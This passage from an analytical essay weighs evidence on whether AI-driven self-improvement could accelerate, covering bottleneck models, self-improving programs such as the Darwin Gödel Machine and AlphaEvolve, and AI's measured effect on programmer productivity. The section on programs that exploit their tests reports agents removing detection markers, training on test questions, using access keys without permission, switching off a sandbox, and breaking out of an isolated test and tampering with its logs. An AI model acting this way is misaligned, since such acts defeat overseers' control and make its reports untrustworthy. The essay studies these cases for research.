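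Defenders of the loop answer that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. If a test at a thousandth of the size is as good as a full one, a company can run a thousand tests with the computation needed for one full test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version and find that it doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates, because a fixed thousandfold gain raises the level of research effort only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments.

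Predicting GPT-4's performance may also have been easier than the predictions researchers need to make. OpenAI was predicting how one method would perform at a larger size, whereas researchers looking for better methods have to predict which of several will perform best at that size. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened with scale, so a small test would have badly underestimated it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computation to find and check.

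AI companies could turn to improvements that need no large experiments, such as better prompts or better "scaffolding", the ordinary software that lets a model use tools or divide up a task. Forethought expects that plentiful AI labour would also find bugs before experiments started and stop experiments as soon as their results were clear. These savings are real, but each has a limit, because once a company has eliminated all its wasted experiments, it can't save any more this way.

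### Limits on working in parallel

Even with enough computers, a million researchers may not be able to work on a problem at once. The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated work but sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is ½, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and then make further changes based on the results.

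Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and recombining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the software as a whole, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

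In Trammell's model, therefore, the loop still fades if *r* is below 1, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion. Historical data provide little evidence about the new quantity, because until now the shortage of researchers has usually mattered more.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the others' notes. But identical copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

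Training runs are the clearest case of work that has to happen in order, because each adjustment to a model depends on the one before. Developers can use better methods to shorten a run instead of training a more capable model. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in efficiency, which a developer could use to make the run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain to put toward the model. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, the loop can keep accelerating, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. However, each generation then improves by less than it could have, and adding researchers cannot shorten a run beyond what the chips and the order of the steps allow.

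### Adding hardware and money

The estimates so far hold the number and quality of chips fixed, which isolates the software loop, but chips are unlikely to stay fixed. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider AI that spreads through the whole economy and also speeds up research outside AI. In their theory of technologies that improve one another, two loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together.

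Suppose *r* is 0.6 for both software and hardware, and AI does the research in both. How much research AI can do depends on the power of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the research effort produces 0.6 doublings of chip power and 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, or 1.2 doublings of research capacity. This is more than the single doubling that produced it, so progress accelerates. In this simple version, progress accelerates whenever the two values of *r* add up to more than 1.

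With *r* for chips at 5 or more, the combined loop seems to be well above the threshold. But those figures include spending on equipment as well as labour, and a new design adds nothing to research until a factory has made the chips. The combined loop may be more likely to accelerate than the software loop, but it may take years to do so. According to Chan and colleagues, the theory also implies that an explosion can happen even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough.

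Better AI also brings in revenue, which companies can spend on chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. This feedback loop is already running, but it eases the compute bottleneck only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips and power.

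### The strength of today's loop

Estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the present loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is *r*
2. how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
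3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The loop keeps accelerating if their product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculated that the feedback loop would speed up only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent, or about three fifths of what is needed.

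If the loop stayed at 0.6 of the threshold, each gain would lead to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. In the long run, software would improve 2.5 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and chips alone, and progress would slow if that growth stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, so a loop that is too weak now could cross the threshold later. The 9 per cent estimate is uncertain, because engineering is only part of research and a faster engineer may just wait longer for experiments. In a note on the paper, two of its writers at METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026).

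Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. Suppose a system splits its computation equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to nothing, the system would become only twice as efficient, as in Brooks's arithmetic about accidental work. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own results, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. The loop might also accelerate only narrowly, with AI becoming excellent at optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at most other work.

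### What would settle the value of *r*

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation they have used to train models since 2024, which would narrow the estimates of software progress. They also ask how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on spending to run these systems. With these figures, economists could calculate *r* for each company without counting papers.

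Company records would still not show what happens when labour grows and compute does not, because the two have always grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

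A combination of the two could measure every quantity in dispute. Suppose teams of 10 and 1,000 identical agents get the same budget for experiments, and the larger team starts out ten times as fast. Since a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast, λ is ½. If each team continues with the same number of agents, and each doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as long as the last, β is about 0.58. That makes *r* about 0.85, so the loop would fade. Because the budget for experiments is fixed, this value already includes the compute bottleneck. Repeating the test with larger budgets would show how far labour can replace experiments, and adding still larger teams would show at what size extra agents stop helping.

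The agents' best discoveries would then need testing at the scale of a leading model, to see whether savings on a small model carry over. Ho and Whitfill point out that such a test takes as much computation as a leading training run, which only a few companies can afford.

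## Experiments with programs that improve programs

Programmers were building small feedback loops decades before anyone proposed experiments to measure *r*. In each loop, one part proposes a change to some code and another tests whether the result is better. How much the code improves depends on both parts and on which code the program can change.

### EURISKO and its predecessor

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics, for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. When AM looked for numbers with very few divisors, it found those with exactly two, which are the primes.

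AM's later discoveries were much less interesting. Lenat had written its heuristics with sets in mind, so they worked poorly for numbers, and AM could not change them. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another, or even itself. EURISKO rated each heuristic with a number that Lenat called "worth", which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable.

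EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. But Lenat regularly went through the program's results and threw out the bad ones, and he claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for himself.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a deeper explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM made new concepts by changing short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change usually produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. A heuristic took far more Lisp to write, so a small change to one usually produced nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat had to design a new language in which useful heuristics were short. EURISKO eventually stopped making progress too, and he concluded that programs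 learn by extending the knowledge they already have, and that his had too little. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a huge hand-written store of everyday knowledge.

### Proof as the judge

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a much stricter test in 2003 for accepting a program's changes to itself. His Gödel machine does its ordinary work while searching for a proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected utility, a numerical measure of success. It makes a rewrite only after finding such a proof. The rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the proof search. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, so it accounts for any better rewrite the machine might have found later.

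Such a proof is hard to find. The machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and the effects of its code, and nobody can write these for a language model working on real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help a program that writes code but might hinder one whose model is used to other tools. Only a trial would show which. Even with perfect axioms, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a workable version of the machine until capable language-model agents arrived, and the later systems it describes replace proofs with tests.

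### The Self-Taught Optimizer

EURISKO had lacked a source of changes that often make sense, and language models provided one. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and three colleagues used a language model to build the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short "improver", a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved programs for a set of other tasks.

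With GPT-4 as the model, the improver got better over several rounds. It adopted well-known search methods, such as keeping several promising versions and combining them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. Such a loop therefore needs a model that is already good enough to make more useful changes than harmful ones. Because the model itself never changed, Zelikman and his colleagues did not call their system full recursive self-improvement.

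### One turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete coding agent, which is a language model together with the scaffolding that gives it tools and instructions. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, but it could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. They tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, and the first agent solved 20 per cent.

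The system keeps an archive of agents, and each turn adds at most one new agent:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working offspring gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
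3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most successful agents go on to a further 140.
5. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The weights keep the system from picking only its best agents. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the second agent.

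In one especially productive turn, which created agent 24, the suggestion was to improve the editing tool. The parent replaced the command that overwrote whole files with one that replaces a specific piece of text, and makes no change if that text is missing or appears more than once. The parent also wrote tests for the new tool, and many later agents built on agent 24. Other turns produced agents that make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

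After 80 turns, which took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks. This was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial systems. Anthropic had reported 49 per cent for the same model in 2024, using a simple scaffold that its engineers had written. The loop therefore turned a poor scaffold into a good one, but there is little sign that the model performed better with it than with a scaffold written by competent engineers.

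### What self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part missing. In one, the original agent made every change, so the agent doing the modifying never improved. Another had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The table gives each version's best score on SWE-bench and on part of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

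| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points and the version without self-modification gained 19. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from ordinary automated programming, in which a fixed program improves another program, and the other 11 points are the evidence for a feedback loop. The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad change could spoil all the later ones.

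The full system, however, cost 22,000 dollars to run, and the version without self-modification about 10,000. The full system produced more agents that could still edit code (51 per cent, compared with 33 per cent), and it had to test each of these on more tasks, at about 350 dollars per 60 tasks. A fairer comparison would have given both versions the same budget, although the cheaper version might not have gained much with more money, since its progress had slowed early in the run.

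The agents also modified only part of the system. The o1 model that suggested what to improve stayed the same throughout, as did the archive and the rule for choosing parents. An agent that became better at writing code could implement o1's suggestions better, but could not improve the suggestions themselves.

The improvements carried over to other models much better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the first agent. The best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Much of the gain on Polyglot may have come from working around weaknesses of o3-mini.

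### AlphaEvolve at Google

Improving a scaffold does not change the model inside it. To go further, a self-improvement loop must improve the model too, and the best evidence on this from industry comes from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that runs on Gemini and evolves many kinds of programs, including some that Google uses to train its Gemini models.

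An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and shows it to a Gemini model, along with other good programs and their scores. The model proposes replacements for particular lines. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program, and stores it with its score. A fast, cheap model proposes most of the changes, and a slower, more capable one occasionally suggests better ones.

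One result is a rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve's rule takes the fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and the fraction *m* of its free memory, and gives the machine a score of

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to a machine with a high score. If the job would use a fifth of a machine's free processor capacity and a fifth of its free memory, the score is −2.4. If it would use a fifth of the processor capacity but four fifths of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both. Google measured the effect after introducing the rule across its data centres and found that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing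 resources.

The result closest to self-improvement involves a kernel (a short program that runs on an AI chip) that multiplies tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the tables into blocks, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The work took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months, whereas Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

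The saving was small because, as in Brooks's argument about accidental work, speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19 per cent less time. If that shortened training by 1 per cent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 per cent. If training methods become twice as efficient every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching that pace would take about two such savings a week.

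AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, another important kernel, 32 per cent faster in one configuration, and simplified a circuit in an upcoming Google chip. Other design software independently found the same simplification. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. Each generation therefore takes far longer than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needs a few hours per agent.

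Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, says that engineers now use the system regularly in chip design. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), work that had taken people months. It also made Spanner, a Google database, write 20 per cent less extra data for each request. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google is reporting its own successes, and outsiders can check the mathematical results but not the savings inside its data centres. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method evidently works outside Google.

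### Agents that improve training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller loop, which Ord lists among the early examples of partly automated AI research. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the prediction has improved and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

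Karpathy had already tuned this code himself, which makes the result more impressive. But a five-minute test favours changes that help quickly and could reject a method whose advantage appears only in longer runs. The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, though that model was much smaller than commercial ones.

Anthropic tests its models on a similar task. Each model gets a program that trains a small language model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

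A factor of 52 on this task and a saving of 1 per cent on Gemini are compatible because the starting points were so different. Anthropic's program leaves much room for improvement, as did the slow Python program that Leiserson and colleagues rewrote, whereas Google's engineers had already spent years removing waste from their training code. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that the models have become much better at optimizing code, but not that a leading model can now be trained 52 times as cheaply or that the models caused their own improvement.

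PostTrainBench, a benchmark that academic researchers released in March 2026, sets a broader task. An agent gets a small language model that has learned only to predict text, one powerful graphics processor and ten hours. It must train the model further to do well on a particular test, such as mathematics or programming, and can choose its own data and methods. The best agent's models scored 23.2 per cent on average, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use.

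This comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers had far more time and computation, but they had to make a model that was useful for many purposes, while each agent had to raise only one score. Specializing sometimes gave an agent the better result. On a test of whether a model calls other software correctly, one agent trained a Google model to score 89 per cent, while Google's own version scored 67. The agents could evidently train a model, but in most cases they did it much less well than a company's specialists.

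### Improving the ability to improve

These experiments leave little doubt that a program can improve the scaffold around a fixed model. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine both did so, and independent groups have built similar systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one called Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself while working on a problem. But a scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits how far their system can go.

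Programs have also improved the training of later models, but only parts of it. AlphaEvolve made one stage of Gemini's training faster, and Karpathy's agent improved a small model's training code. People chose the tasks, wrote the scoring functions and decided what to do with the results. No agent in these experiments trained a better model, put that model in charge and repeated the process.

A self-improving program also has to become better at making improvements. The Self-Taught Optimizer did this in a narrow sense, since its later improvers were better at improving other programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 11 extra points from self-modification and had a larger share of working offspring, and both results are evidence that it became better at making improvements too. AlphaEvolve can rewrite the instructions it gives to Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues found that its results on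 matrix multiplication were worse without this feature.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that agents better at fixing software are also better at modifying themselves. Work on its successors suggests that this is often wrong. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because its designers found that the highest-scoring agents did not always have the best descendants. An agent with a mediocre score but good tools for testing its changes might produce better descendants than a high-scoring agent with messy code.

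Another successor, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that produces new agents, which the original did not allow. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, this improved performance on several kinds of task. Hyperagents' developers report that the agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, and that these additions also helped on new kinds of task. This is the clearest case so far of a program improving the way it improves, though the underlying model remained fixed.

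The loop would accelerate only if these gains also kept getting larger or arriving faster, which none of the experiments shows. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept making progress. Their scores could not have shown much acceleration, because an agent that already solves half its tasks can at most double its score. A better measure would be how much computation each generation of agents needs to make the same improvement to a program it has not seen before.

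### Programs that exploit their tests

Each of these loops keeps whatever scores well, so a program can succeed by raising its score without doing the task better. In an early example, one of EURISKO's heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. The heuristics could edit nearly all of EURISKO's code, so they could have edited any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the program, including the safeguards, where they could not change it.

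The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in a separate experiment. When an agent's conversation became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped using its tools and wrote out made-up results instead, including passing results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect the problem, they added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one.

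One agent improved without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the record, despite instructions not to change them, so the model had no markers to copy and the detector flagged nothing. The agents could not see the detector's code while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

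Agents on PostTrainBench sometimes trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded a model already trained for the purpose and submitted it. Some found access keys to commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The Self-Taught Optimizer occasionally wrote code that switched off the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Its developers did not claim that it was trying to escape. A model that changes code at random points will sometimes change a safety setting, and a loop that rewards speed may keep the change.

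More capable agents can take more drastic steps. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. These agents were not improving themselves, but a self-improving program would need the same kind of automatic scoring and would build its successors from whatever scored best.

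Picking the agent with the best test score can exaggerate progress even if no program cheats. Suppose 40 agents each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a random task. If each takes its own test of 50 random tasks, the highest score will, through luck, average about 44 per cent. A system that keeps the best agent will seem to have gained 14 points without improving at all. Luck may have inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on Polyglot in a similar way. Its best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the improvement was real but about a third smaller than the 50-task scores suggested.

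Google's engineers guarded against such errors by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change and by testing its work on new cases. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that already have room for a job, so a bad rule might waste capacity but could not put a job where it would not fit. The engineers developed the rule on old records from the data centres and checked it on recent ones before using it. Human experts confirmed that the final FlashAttention code was correct for every possible input.

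These precautions work because a computer can measure speed and, in many cases, check correctness. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test changes to AI systems quickly, whereas research in fields such as biology might rely on slower and less reliable feedback from the real world. But even in AI research, it is hard to write a test that distinguishes a model with better judgement from one that merely scores higher with the people or programs grading it.

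Keeping the test out of the program's reach prevents the crudest cheating, but it also means that the loop can't improve the test. Once agents solve nearly every task or find a way around the test, somebody has to do the skilled work of writing a better one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They discovered many of the requirements only after the experiments had begun, much as Brooks's clients found out what they wanted only after trying a version of the program.

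## What AI now does in software and AI research work

The loop in premise 4 would begin with AI doing the work of programmers and AI researchers. AI has done a good deal of both kinds of work since 2025, so researchers can measure whether it has made programmers more productive and whether AI improves faster as a result. For comparison, Kurzweil estimated that programmer productivity doubled about every six years, a gain of 12 per cent a year.

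### Programmers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

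Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. The slowdown may apply only to people using early-2025 models on a large project they know better than any assistant could. Their mistaken belief matters more, because much of the other evidence on productivity, including Kurzweil's six-year figure, comes from people's impressions of their own speed.

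METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR calls the results unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

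AI helps most on the missing tasks, so the true gain is probably larger than the measured one. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as the tools become more useful.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a company's records to analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

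The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

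Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so this figure is less reliable than one from a randomized trial. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who have not yet started, produced estimates of 14 and 18 per cent for the gain, but neither is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

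The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would probably have shrunk if engineers had been splitting changes to meet targets. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how much the additional code was worth.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference, but the result fits the old complaint that existing systems slow programmers down.

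A 1.46-fold gain would take more than three years at Kurzweil's rate, but AI chips gain about that much in price-performance each year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Programmers would need such a gain every year to keep up with the chips, so a single one does not end the lag in premise 2. The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It set no limit on spending, and the monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. According to He and colleagues, their results are an upper bound for the industry.

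### From code written to software used

Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

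Other companies have had more trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes records from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review also became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

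*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the gain at every stage of production. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

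| Output per developer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The drop from 17.3 to 3.9 may matter little, because lines of code aren't valuable in themselves and AI can produce many of them. The later drops matter more, because developers still have to decide whether the changes belong in the program, make them work together and judge when a version is ready.

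Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, so additional code is a poor substitute for human effort. In their model, if human effort at the next stage stays fixed, an unlimited supply of code can multiply that stage's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here σ is the elasticity of 0.25, and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more code. The limit is 1.26 if θ is ½, and only about 2.2 even if θ is 0.9. In practice developers can use the time they save on writing code to review it, which raises the limit somewhat.

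The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though only slightly in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of apps find almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, but the data cannot distinguish these explanations. People also have limited time for apps, so flat usage does not prove that the new ones are worthless.

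These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes nearly all the code in an AI laboratory. A researcher who writes a program to run an experiment doesn't need customers and may not need a formal release. So more of the gain from faster coding could carry over to AI research than to app stores.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. *Vibe Coding* reports that Google's chief executive put AI's share of his company's new code at 75 per cent in 2026.

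AI's share of code is lower where outsiders can check it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests. This figure is a minimum because AI often leaves no trace. Public code may also differ from the code that laboratories keep private.

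AI can write a large share of the code without making engineers much more productive. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 lines for charts and tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI's share is then 80 per cent, but the engineer's own output is unchanged. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives this reason for guessing that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of the code would be less than twice as productive.

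Anthropic's second measure is closer to what a feedback loop requires. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work itself with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how they rate research would affect the trend.

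OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the *successful* tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

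The companies choose what to publish and define the terms themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on such "patchy, voluntary releases".

### Whether AI research has sped up

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

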